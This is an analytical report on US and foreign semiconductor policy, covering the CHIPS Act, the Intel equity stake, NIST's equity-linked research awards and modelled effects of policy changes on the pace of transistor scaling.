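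The legal case against Natcast is reasonably strong, but it does not explain why the three facilities lost their funding, because NIST could have taken over the projects as well as the centre. One former official estimated that NIST would have needed 200 to 300 more people to carry out Natcast's plans. Almost everyone at the Commerce Department who had overseen the centre had already left. According to Zhang's sources, the administration also wanted different research, with results before the end of Trump's term.

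### A tenth of Intel

In November 2024 Intel won a grant of about $7.9 billion for factories, to be paid in stages as it built them. The Pentagon also awarded it $3.2 billion of CHIPS Act money for Secure Enclave, a programme to make advanced chips for defence. Intel had received $2.2 billion of the factory grant by August 2025, when the US government agreed to take a 9.9 percent stake in Intel in return for the remaining $5.7 billion and the Secure Enclave money.

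The new agreement freed Intel from its construction milestones, which reduced the government's influence over how quickly the company builds. It also lets the government buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its manufacturing business. Intel's finance chief said the deal was meant partly to discourage the company from selling that business.

An Intel shareholder sued the company's chief executive and Lutnick in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s 10% Stake Sale to US Draws Lawsuit* (2026). The shareholder argues in the complaint, quoted in RealClearMarkets' *How the Federal Government Turned Intel Into a Puppet* (2026), that no law authorises the government to acquire stock in Intel or any other public company. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* similarly argues that Congress authorised grants, not exchanges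 of money for shares. Todd Young, a Republican senator who helped write the legislation, also said Congress had not intended such stakes.

The Commerce Department replies that its discretion over grants lets it attach conditions, including requiring a company to issue shares. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* adds that Intel formally consented, unlike the steel companies whose mills President Truman seized in 1952. However, Trump had called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive shortly before the deal, which makes that consent less reassuring.

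Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed an amendment to the Act that would have required equity in return for subsidies, but Congress did not adopt it. This slightly weakens the government's case, though Congress may have declined to require equity without meaning to forbid it.

When it rejected Natcast, the administration insisted that an agency needs specific permission from Congress to create a corporation. The 1945 law behind that requirement probably does not cover the Intel deal, since a minority stake does not give the government control and Intel is not acting as a federal agency. Even so, the administration read its powers under the CHIPS Act more broadly when it took the Intel shares than when it rejected Natcast.

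The argument for taking equity is that taxpayers should share the gains if a subsidised company recovers. ITIF replies that new shares dilute existing ones and make it harder for Intel to raise money later, even though the grants were supposed to offset foreign subsidies. Officials may also protect a company the government has invested in, as Britain and France protected their national champions. Other chip designers have reason to wonder whether the government will press them to use Intel's factories, though the stake may also reassure them that Intel will keep those factories open.

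### Research money in return for shares

After taking over the research centre, NIST invited proposals for at least $10 million each and strongly recommended that applicants offer taxpayers a financial return. In December 2025 it signed a letter of intent to give xLight, a Californian start-up, $150 million in exchange for $150 million of its shares. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026) confirmed the award in June 2026. By comparison, xLight's latest private funding round had raised $40 million, according to Manufacturing Dive (2025).

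xLight is developing a free-electron laser, which accelerates electrons to nearly the speed of light and sends them past rows of magnets. The magnets make the electrons swerve from side to side and give off light. This method needs no tin, so it avoids the debris that dirties the mirror in today's EUV sources, and it could produce much more power.

More power would lower the cost of each exposure. Suppose a lithography machine spends 12 seconds exposing each wafer and 6 seconds moving and aligning it, so it processes 200 wafers an hour. With twice the light, the exposure would take 6 seconds and the machine could process 300. If the machine and its light source cost no more than before, the purchase cost per wafer would fall by a third. But an accelerator is large and expensive, so a factory might need to share one among several machines, which would all stop if it broke down.

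xLight also hopes to study wavelengths shorter than 13.5 nanometres. By the resolution formula, halving the wavelength would halve the smallest feature if the aperture stayed the same, though it would also require new mirrors and resists. The company plans to start using its prototype in 2028, in the same Albany complex where the government had cancelled its EUV funding. EUV took 18 years to get from a full-scale prototype to commercial products. Even if xLight needs only half as long, its laser would not affect chip production until about 2037.

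Most of the other new awards have less to do with smaller transistors:

| Announced in 2026 | Recipients | Amount | Main purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | xLight | $150 million | EUV light source | final |
| July | seven companies | up to $874 million | memory, optical links, packaging and other parts for AI computing | letters of intent |
| September | five companies | up to $775 million | quantum computing | final |
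| October | four companies | up to $389 million | power chips and materials | letters of intent |
| November | Diraq | up to $38 million | quantum computing | final |

The July figures come from *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026), the September figures from *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached* (Hsiao, 2026), and the October total from *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies* (NIST, 2026). The awards in the table total about $2.2 billion. xLight's share is 7 percent, and GlobalFoundries could receive $675 million, or 30 percent. Blessing reports that in 2018 GlobalFoundries gave up trying to make chips below 12 nanometres.

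Cytera welcomes the shift because AI systems also depend on how quickly data moves between processors and memory. Optical links and better packaging can improve computing performance in this way, but they do not put more transistors on a chip. Cytera also praises the July awards for avoiding permanent state ownership, but *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* (Nazzaro, 2026) reports that all seven companies must give the government a minority stake.

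Two former officials told Zhang they expected the new approach to favour companies' products over exploratory research. xLight's laser does not fit that prediction well, because it is risky and far from the market. The approach is a more serious problem for research that helps everyone but earns its inventors little. DARPA could not have bought shares in the simplified chip-design rules that universities taught, or in the Berkeley research group that developed the FinFET.

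### Japan, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan

Other governments were trying to attract or keep advanced factories during the same years:

| Government | Main support | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | about ¥1.7 trillion ($11 billion) for Rapidus by 2025 | 2-nanometre prototype in 2025, mass production planned for 2027 |
| European Union | aim of more than €43 billion in public and private investment | EUV production at Intel in Ireland since 2023, planned German factory cancelled |
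| South Korea | 33 trillion won ($23 billion) package, much of it loans, and a 20% tax credit for large chipmakers | Samsung began 2-nanometre production in late 2025 |
| Taiwan | tax credits of 25% for research and 5% for advanced equipment | TSMC began 2-nanometre production in late 2025 |

The sums measure different things. A won of lending costs a government much less than a won of grants. The European figure, from *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (Hashimzade and Sun, 2026), is money the EU hoped to raise, not money in its own budget.

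Rapidus is the boldest of these projects. Eight Japanese companies founded it in 2022 with only ¥7.3 billion, so the state has taken nearly all the early financial risk. Japan's most advanced factories for logic chips were then at about 40 nanometres, and Rapidus is trying to go straight to 2 nanometres. It licensed the technology from IBM, much as Taiwan's ITRI had licensed a process from RCA, but RCA's process was old and thoroughly tested, while IBM had demonstrated its 2-nanometre technology only in a laboratory. A working prototype transistor is also weak evidence of yield. Rapidus still has to show that it can make large chips cheaply and find enough customers to use a factory's full capacity.

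Japan has also made a less risky investment, subsidising a TSMC factory in Kumamoto that makes older kinds of chips. The factory was completed in 2024, and TSMC is now building a more advanced one next door. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the first factory helped prepare for the second by building relationships with suppliers and training workers. If so, subsidies for older chips can help a region go on to make newer ones.

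The EU Chips Act of 2023 aimed to raise Europe's share of world chip production from about 10 percent to 20 percent by 2030. If world production doubled by then, European production would have to quadruple. In April 2025 the EU's auditors cited a forecast that the share would reach only 11.7 percent. Three months later, Intel cancelled a factory in Magdeburg for which Germany had offered about €10 billion. A joint venture led by TSMC is building a factory in Dresden with €5 billion of German aid, but it will make chips well behind the leading edge.

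All 27 EU member states called for a revision of the European Chips Act in September 2025, and the European Commission began consulting on one. Critics of the original Act thought its market-share target was unrealistic and wanted more emphasis on Europe's existing strengths, such as lithography and power chips. Those changes would do more for scaling than another factory if they sped up research at ASML or IMEC.

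South Korea and Taiwan had less to build from scratch. Of the policies in the table, Taiwan's tax credit for research is aimed most directly at improving technology, although TSMC would have done much of that research anyway. South Korea raised its tax credit from 15 to 20 percent in 2025, after Samsung had planned its 2-nanometre process.

### Did production dates move?

Several companies changed the dates for new American factories after the CHIPS Act became law. The Congressional Research Service gives these examples:

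| Factory | Date of change | Start of production | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's first in Arizona | July 2023 | 2024 to 2025 | too few skilled workers |
| Samsung in Texas | December 2023 | 2024 to 2025 | reportedly slow subsidies |
| TSMC's second in Arizona | January 2024 | 2026 to 2027 or later | partly uncertain subsidies |
| Intel in Ohio | February 2025 | 2026 to 2030 | business needs and demand |
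| Micron in New York | November 2025 | 2028 to late 2030 | labour and supply shortages |
| TSMC's second in Arizona | December 2025 | 2028 to 2027 | demand for AI chips |

The first four changes came before the government voided Natcast's funding and took its stake in Intel, so those decisions cannot have caused them. The original policy may have caused some of the delays. Companies planned factories expecting subsidies, but the Commerce Department only opened applications in February 2023 and announced its first final award in September 2024. However, the companies had an incentive to blame slow subsidies, since they were asking for the money.

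Micron's delay came after August 2025, even though it had a signed award and a larger tax credit by then. Its plan to fill more than 200 acres of wetland also required an environmental review. Samsung postponed production in Texas again, to 2026, while it looked for customers. In July 2025 it signed a $16.5 billion contract with Tesla. TSMC moved up the schedule for its second factory because its customers wanted more AI chips.

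Intel's Ohio factory is the best test of the equity deal, since the company no longer has to meet construction milestones. Intel warned in July 2025 that it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers. It was still building in June 2026, but its published schedule did not show faster progress. World chip sales in March 2026 were 79 percent higher than a year earlier, so strong demand may have hidden some harm from policy uncertainty.

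These dates do not measure the pace of scaling itself. TSMC started 2-nanometre production in Taiwan in 2025, as it had planned several years earlier. Intel began high-volume production of 18A, its rival to TSMC's 2-nanometre process, in Arizona in late 2025. It had hoped to have 18A ready in the second half of 2024, but most of this delay, too, came before the policy changes.

### Jobs

The most detailed evaluation of the Act so far is *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2026), a January working paper that compares counties the Act was likely to affect with other counties. It estimates that the Act directly created 15,000 to 16,000 jobs in the semiconductor industry and another 15,000 to 30,000 in related work. It also finds higher wages in the affected counties.

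The estimate of indirect jobs is less certain. One of the economists gave an earlier range of 28,000 to 35,000 in an interview for Columbia SIPA's *Faculty Spotlight*, and the lower end has since fallen by almost half. Evidence on total employment in the affected counties was mixed, so it is unclear how many of the new workers would otherwise have had different jobs nearby.

Much of the hiring happened before Biden signed the Act. Companies apparently began recruiting after the Senate passed an earlier version in June 2021, because they expected the subsidies. This is plausible, since a factory takes years to plan. But the chip shortage also gave them a reason to expand, and it would have affected counties with chip factories more than others. The researchers tried to separate the two effects, though comparing counties cannot do this perfectly.

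Dividing the $30.7 billion in grants by 30,000 to 45,000 jobs gives about $680,000 to $1 million per job, but this is a poor measure of value for money. The government had paid out little of the money when the hiring took place, many factories had yet to open, and the figure leaves out the tax credit. Job creation was also a secondary aim, as the economists acknowledge, and it does not in itself make transistors denser or cheaper.

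### Can rival subsidies leave both countries better off?

Hashimzade and Sun built a model of two countries that each subsidise research by one company. The home country also taxes the foreign company's sales, and the companies choose how much to produce and how much research to do. Leaving out improvements in quality, the price of each company's product is

price = a − (1 − b) × own output − m × rival's output

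Here a is the basic level of demand. The network effect, b, measures how much more valuable a product becomes as more people use it. The value of m is 1 if the two products are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if each makes the other more useful.

Buyers ignore the benefit that their purchases bring to other users, so they buy too little. A subsidy can correct this, but it can also take sales from the rival. When the products are unrelated, the home government's best subsidy is 1/(1 + 2(1 − b)) of research costs, where b is the strength of the network effect. This is a third of research costs when there is no network effect and half when b is 0.5.

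In Hashimzade and Sun's examples, when the products are moderately similar (m = 0.25), the home country gains from the contest and the foreign country always loses. When the products are almost unrelated (m = 0.01), both countries gain if the network effect is strong enough. They gain more easily when the products complement each other, and when research improves the product instead of cutting its cost.

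In Hashimzade and Sun's model, a larger subsidy in one country makes a larger one worthwhile in the other, which they say is consistent with the recent series of chip subsidies. But the response can be very small. With their example costs, m = 0.25 and no network effect, raising the home subsidy from a third to half of research costs raises the best foreign subsidy only from 2.2 to 2.6 percent. Fear of losing factories in a war or trade dispute probably explains more of the recent spending.

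The examples are illustrative and do not use data from the chip industry. They suggest that subsidies for TSMC, Samsung and Intel to make similar processors would mostly move profits between countries. American support for processors and South Korean support for memory are more likely to help both countries, since a computer needs both kinds of chip. The model covers only research subsidies, so it fits Taiwan's research credit better than the $39 billion Congress provided for factories. It leaves out what companies learn from each other, which would make gains for both countries more likely, and the cost of building the same kind of factory in several places, which would make those gains less likely.

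## How much the pace of scaling depends on public policy today

Estimating how much a policy would change the pace of scaling requires knowing how much progress a given amount of research produces and how much of that research depends on governments.

### Eighteen times the research for the same growth

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They calculated the number of researchers by dividing the combined research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment makers by the average income of American men with a college degree. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired rather than a headcount, so it also reflects spending on machines and materials.

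To measure progress, Bloom and colleagues used the number of transistors on a processor, which doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014. That is steady growth of 35 percent a year, compounded continuously. They then applied a simple relation:

growth = research productivity × research effort

Growth stayed at about 35 percent while effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity must have fallen 18-fold. That is a decline of 6.8 percent a year, which halves productivity about every ten years.

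The estimated rise in research effort depends on which research is counted. IBM and Samsung also work on products other than chips, and by 2010 only 8 percent of Intel's patents were for semiconductors. If each company's spending is weighted by the share of its patents that are for semiconductors, effort rose 8-fold, compared with 26-fold under a broader count. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold rise, but only because the company was tiny in 1971.

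### Objections to the measure

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, show how a few assumptions could eliminate the rise in research needed for each doubling. They halve the 8-fold figure because many semiconductor patents now concern other products, like solar cells and sensors. They divide it by four because the most talented people may have moved into software, and halve it again because old companies may be slow to use new ideas. That leaves half as much effective research as in 1971. They offer this only as an exercise, and think it extremely unlikely that the research needed stayed constant. The adjustment for talent is the weakest step, because a measure based on spending already gives less weight to researchers who earn less.

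They also object to how Bloom's group defines an idea, as something that raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity has risen about 64,000-fold. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly questions why going from 32 million to 64 million times the 1970 density should take no more work than the first doubling. This is a fair objection to the claim that people are running out of ideas, but it matters less for policy because Moore's law is itself a percentage trend.

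*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) found that American companies get more patents per unit of research than they used to. This finding and Bloom's could both be right, because the newer data cover all industries and a typical chip patent may contribute less to density than it once did.

The main problem with using this measure to judge government policy is that it covers only companies. If a university discovers a better material, the discovery shows up as higher research productivity, not as more effort. The 18-fold rise therefore does not directly measure public research.

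### What a cut in research would do

Bloom and colleagues also give a version in which progress gets harder as technology advances:

growth = α × research effort / A^β

A is the number of transistors on a chip, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Dividing the 6.8 percent annual fall in research productivity by the 35 percent growth in transistors gives a β of about 0.2, compared with 3.4 for the American economy as a whole. By this measure, chips have been an unusually good field for research, and productivity fell so fast only because companies expanded their research so fast.

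Suppose that research effort grows 6.8 percent a year, and that a policy permanently makes it 10 percent smaller than it would have been. Effort at any later date then equals what it would have been about a year and a half earlier:

delay = ln(1/0.9) / 0.068 ≈ 1.5 years

At first, growth in transistors drops from 35 to 31.5 percent a year, and the doubling time lengthens from 2.0 to 2.2 years. But with slower progress, the remaining problems get harder more slowly, so growth gradually returns to 35 percent. The trend then continues 1.5 years late, and a chip at any given date has about 40 percent fewer transistors than it would have had.

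The delay builds up slowly, from about five weeks after the first year to nine months after ten years. A government could therefore cut research and see almost no effect on chips during its term.

A lasting fall in the growth of effort slows scaling more than a one-time cut does. If effort grew 3.4 percent a year instead of 6.8, growth in transistors would eventually halve. If effort stopped growing altogether, growth in transistors would fall from 35 to 21 percent a year within a decade and keep falling.

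The 1.5-year delay depends on how fast effort has been growing, but not on β. If effort rose 8-fold, it grew 4.8 percent a year, and the same 10 percent cut causes a delay of 2.2 years. If it rose 4-fold, as Guzey's group estimates before adjusting for talent, the delay is 3.3 years. So if Bloom overstated the rise in effort, as some critics think, a 10 percent cut causes a longer delay.

Researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number may not double the flow of ideas. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) conservatively estimates that 100 times the research effort in one year would produce only about 30 times the progress. In the formula, duplication of roughly this size leaves the eventual delay unchanged, but half of that delay takes about 14 years to appear instead of 11.

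### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, every dollar of research is interchangeable. Khan (2017) gives reasons to doubt this in the dissertation *Scaling Moore's Wall*. Chip companies had moved most basic research out of their own laboratories, public funding had stagnated, and nobody had found a successor to the silicon transistor.

In 2005 chip companies started the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative to look for a replacement for the silicon transistor. It paid universities to work on new kinds of switch and received about $20 million a year, some of it from the federal government. Company engineers compared the candidates by speed, energy use and size, and found none that could simply replace the silicon transistor. DARPA, which had $80 million in "Beyond Silicon" programmes in 2005–06, shifted its attention to quantum computing. Federal agencies reported spending about $90 million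 a year on nanoelectronics between 2011 and 2015.

Private investors had little reason to fill the gap. A new kind of switch could make a chipmaker's factories and skills less valuable, and its rivals might profit from the discovery just as much. Venture capitalists backed 36 semiconductor companies from 2007 to 2011, fewer than the 44 they had backed in 2003 alone.

If private research can't replace publicly funded basic research, cutting that funding could slow scaling permanently. For example, if the cuts made α, which Bloom's group holds constant, fall by 1 percent a year, growth in transistors would settle at about 30 percent a year instead of 35. Nobody has measured whether this effect exists or how large it is.

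Warnings of this kind have a mixed record. ITIF (2013) warned that Moore's law would probably stop, possibly as soon as 2020, without significant investment in radically new chips. Companies have since reached the 2-nanometre node with silicon, and Khan himself devotes a chapter to earlier predictions that wrongly placed limits on scaling. Industry also took over EUV development when federal funding ended, but EUV had already shown some promise, and Khan is concerned about ideas that have not.

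Physical limits are another complication. *Below the Surface* (2026) argues that in Moore's law they are hard to separate from rising research costs. If transistors are close to a size below which they cannot work, increasing or cutting research will change the pace of scaling less than the formula predicts.

AI systems could also supply some of the missing effort, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that extra thinking becomes less useful if physical experiments do not keep up. This is a serious constraint in chipmaking, where testing an idea may require an EUV machine and months of processing. Shared research factories like those Natcast lost could therefore become more valuable as AI improves.

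### Who pays for scaling in 2026

Companies fund most semiconductor scaling. TSMC spent NT$246.4 billion (about $8 billion) on research in 2025, 21 percent more than the year before. ASML spent nearly €5 billion, roughly 15 percent of its sales. Together they spent more than $13 billion, and Intel, Samsung and the other toolmakers spend many billions more.

The CHIPS Act's research money averaged $2.2 billion a year, and only part of it was for making transistors smaller. American public research therefore contributes, on a generous estimate, a tenth of the world's total research on scaling. The $90 million a year that went to nanoelectronics is about 1 percent of TSMC's current research budget.

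Companies also pay for most of the factories. TSMC's capital spending was $40.9 billion in 2025, according to TelecomLead's *TSMC Delivers Record 2025 Revenue and Profit*, and the company plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. The $6.6 billion American grant for its Arizona factories equals about a tenth of its planned spending for 2026.

Demand for AI is now the main source of this money. TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.72 billion, 41.2 percent more than a year earlier (Nordqvist, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, 2026). High-performance computing, which includes AI chips and ordinary computer processors, accounted for 68 percent of revenue and smartphones for 21 percent, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*台积电第三季度净利润创新高，2026年全年美元营收同比增速预期上调至约44%*, 2026). Nvidia, which designs AI chips and has TSMC make them, had revenue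 of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, Xinhua reported in November 2026. Its revenue had doubled in a year, and about 93 percent of it came from data centres.

Thompson and Spanuth (2019), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, describe how such demand can drive a cycle in which better chips attract more buyers, whose money pays for the next improvement. Personal computers kept the cycle going in the 2000s, when their sales grew 9 percent a year. Khan, Ahn and colleagues, in *Understanding the Global Semiconductor R&D Landscape*, call AI the chip industry's largest source of demand today.

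So far the extra money has not brought new nodes sooner. TSMC took about three years to get from 3 nanometres to 2. It plans to start production of the next full node, A14, about three years after that, in 2028, according to *台积电法说会*, 张's account of the company's October 2026 call with investors. TSMC also plans to wait until 2030 to adopt High NA EUV machines, when it expects them to be mature and cheap enough. AI money may be keeping the gap between nodes from growing as each node becomes more expensive. It may also have arrived too late to affect A14, which was already in development.

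### How fast chips are improving now

Transistor density is growing far more slowly than it used to. TSMC's annual report describes A14 as having "full-node" improvements, but the company's stated gain in logic density over the 2-nanometre process is only a little above 20 percent. Its stated gain from the improved 3-nanometre process to 2 nanometres was a little above 15 percent. These figures imply that density is growing by roughly 6 to 7 percent a year and would take ten years or more to double.

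This slowdown is hard to reconcile with a β of 0.2, since research spending has kept rising. Progress now seems to be getting harder at a faster rate than it did between 1971 and 2014. The delay formula can still hold, because it does not contain β. If effort is now growing faster than 6.8 percent a year, as TSMC's is, a given cut causes a shorter delay.

The cost of a transistor is harder to track because chipmakers do not publish wafer prices. Khan reported in 2017 that costs were no longer falling at their historical rate. Press reports put the price of a 2-nanometre wafer 10 to 50 percent above that of a 3-nanometre wafer. With 15 percent more transistors on each wafer, the price per transistor would be between 4 percent lower and 30 percent higher.

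Prices can rise without production costs rising. TSMC's gross margin rose from 56 percent in 2024 to 66 percent in the third quarter of 2026. At those margins, a wafer that cost $100 to make would have sold for about $230 in 2024 and $300 in 2026. AI demand is helping to fund new technology, partly by raising the price of existing technology.

AI chips have improved much faster than transistors. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the peak computing performance buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips rose about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, after adjusting for inflation, with a 90 percent range of 36 to 66 percent. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced older Nvidia chips. TSMC makes Blackwell on nearly the same process as the previous generation, so most of that jump came from design and packaging.

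| Measure | Recent change per year |
|---|---|
| Logic density at TSMC's leading edge | about 6 to 7% |
| Price per transistor | between a small fall and a substantial rise |
| AI-chip performance per dollar | 49% |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 150% |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which puts the growth at 2.5 times a year. Better performance per dollar accounts for a factor of 1.49, so higher spending must account for the remaining factor of about 1.68, which means more than half of the growth comes from buying more chips. If spending on AI chips stopped rising, the computing power sold each quarter would immediately grow much more slowly. A halt in density gains could take years to show an effect, because designers could keep finding improvements like Blackwell's.

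### Six changes of policy

The delay formula allows a rough comparison of five possible changes. The second column contains assumptions, explained below, and the delays follow from them.

| Change | Assumed effect on research effort | Delay after ten years | Eventual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of American public chip research | −10% | 9 months | 1.5 years |
| End of factory subsidies worldwide | −3% | under 3 months | 5 months |
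| Wider export controls and tariffs | −2% | under 2 months | under 4 months |
| Rules that halve demand for AI chips | −25% | about 2 years | about 4 years |
| Easing of rivalry with China | +5% | 4 months sooner | 9 months sooner |

A blockade of Taiwan or a war over it would interrupt production as well as research, so it needs a separate estimate.

### Cuts to public research

The 10 percent in the table is for a case in which the United States stops all its public chip research and no company or foreign government replaces any of it. American public research probably makes up less than a tenth of the total, so 1.5 years is a high estimate if public and private research are equally productive. If Khan is right that basic research has no private substitute, the loss could be larger and permanent.

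A cut to early research would affect chips late, because new ideas can take more than a decade to reach factories, as EUV and the FinFET did. The ideas for chips of the early 2030s are already in company laboratories, so a cut in 2026 would mostly affect chips of the late 2030s and after. Losing facilities that test nearly finished ideas could affect chips sooner.

Public funding also affects scaling through training. University research grants support doctoral students, so a cut would reduce the supply of new engineers within five or six years. TSMC works with American and European research consortia and with leading universities, so the cut would have some effect even on a Taiwanese company. TSMC could hire elsewhere, but other chipmakers would be trying to hire the same people.

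### An end to subsidies

Ending factory subsidies would mainly change where companies build. TSMC can pay for its own factories, and without American grants and tax credits it would probably build more of them in Taiwan, where they cost less. Cheaper factories could leave it a little more money for research.

Companies trying to catch up, such as Intel and Japan's Rapidus, would suffer more. If either gave up, TSMC would face less competition and ASML would have one fewer customer for its newest machines. The assumed 3 percent fall in research allows for some of this. That figure would be too low if Samsung also left the leading edge, because TSMC could then slow down without losing customers.

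The formula does not account for the insurance that subsidies provide against a war in Taiwan. Ending subsidies would concentrate advanced chipmaking further there, which would make a war more damaging.

### Wider export controls and tariffs

Lost sales under the MATCH Act might cut ASML's research spending by €300 million to €900 million a year. That is probably no more than 1 or 2 percent of the world's spending on scaling research, which is why the table shows such a short delay.

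The average could hide a bottleneck, though, because chipmakers can buy EUV machines only from ASML. A loss of €900 million would equal about 18 percent of ASML's research spending. If the cut were spread evenly across projects, a machine that needed ten years of development would take about twelve, though ASML would more likely protect its most important projects.

TSMC has less to lose from controls. China accounted for 9 percent of its revenue in 2025 and North America for 75 percent. As long as TSMC is struggling to meet demand, it could sell most of the capacity freed by losing Chinese customers to other buyers.

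Tariffs on chipmaking machines would partly cancel the subsidies for American factories. If imported machines made up 70 percent of the cost of a $20 billion factory, a 25 percent tariff on them would add $3.5 billion, half the value of the 35 percent tax credit. A tariff on chips would raise prices for American computer makers and data-centre owners. Neither tariff would change the pace of scaling much unless it reduced worldwide demand, because companies could build and sell elsewhere.

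### A blockade or war over Taiwan

Losing access to Taiwan would do the most damage of any of these changes, and do it fastest. TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips and develops its new processes there. Its expansion abroad will reduce this dependence only slowly, because over the next few years it plans 13 advanced factories and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six elsewhere.

A blockade of Taiwan could stop chip production without damaging any factories. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and chip factories need continuous power, chemicals and spare parts. If the blockade lasted six months, TSMC might lose that much production, any wafers in process, and some time restarting its machines. Foreign customers would probably move future orders elsewhere, even if that meant using worse processes.

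A war could destroy factories or scatter the engineers who know how to run them. The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that permanently replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. Even at its enlarged 2026 budget, TSMC would need more than five years to spend that much. ASML and the other toolmakers would also have to equip the replacement factories while supplying everyone else.

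A destructive war would not end leading-edge production, since Intel and Samsung also make 2-nanometre-class chips. But most customers would have to use older processes or wait. The war would probably set back the supply of leading-edge chips by three to five years, and the setback could easily be longer. The next nodes would probably slip too, because much of the experience needed to develop them is in Taiwan.

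A recession would add to the damage. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of world output, and that a blockade would cost about half as much. But scarce chips would sell at very high prices, which would give Intel and Samsung money and a strong reason to expand.

### Rules that reduce demand for AI

A government could reduce demand for AI chips without intending to affect chipmaking, for example by limiting the computing power that companies may use to train AI systems or by restricting data centres. If such rules halved TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, its total revenue would fall by 34 percent.

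Research spending would probably fall by less than revenue. In 2025 TSMC's revenue grew 32 percent, but its research spending grew only 21 percent. If the same relation held when revenue fell, a 34 percent loss of revenue would reduce research spending by about 25 percent. The table uses this figure, which assumes that the whole industry's research spending would respond as TSMC's did in one unusually good year.

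There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect. TSMC expects its revenue to grow 44 percent in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), so a 34 percent fall would leave revenue slightly below its 2025 level. TSMC was already developing a new node every three years at that level of revenue. It expects to begin trial production of A14 in 2027, so it would probably finish that node on time and postpone some of the factories planned for it. The nodes after 2030 would be at more risk.

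The kind of rule would also matter. A limit on the number of operations used for training would mostly reduce orders for chips. A limit on electricity would reduce orders too, but it would raise the value of chips that do more computation per watt, and smaller transistors are one way to get them.

Either rule would affect the total amount of AI computing much sooner than it would affect scaling. If companies halved their spending on AI chips, the computing power sold each quarter would fall by about half within months.

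### An easing of rivalry

If the United States and its allies lifted their export controls, Chinese chipmakers would buy more foreign machines, and the sales would pay for research at the companies that make them. Some Chinese engineers could also move from copying old machines to solving new problems. If all this added 5 percent to useful research, the scaling trend would eventually run about nine months ahead of where it would be with the controls in place.

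If the controls were eased, China would probably still keep its own toolmakers, because it has seen how quickly foreign supplies can stop. The copying would therefore shrink more slowly than the controls did. Foreign toolmakers would also hesitate to build capacity for Chinese customers, since a later government might cut off those sales.

Governments might also lose interest in paying for research. The United States created SEMATECH partly out of fear of Japan and passed the CHIPS Act partly out of fear of China. Khan noted in 2017 that the search for a successor to the silicon transistor lacked support of this kind, because chipmakers everywhere faced the same problem and the United States was not clearly behind. If easing rivalry cut American public research by half, that could cancel the whole 5 percent gain.

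The largest benefit of easing might be a lower risk of war over Taiwan. If a war would set back the supply of leading-edge chips by four years, reducing its probability over the next decade from 10 to 5 percent would cut the expected delay by about two and a half months. That is less than the nine months above, but a war would do far more harm than a delayed node.
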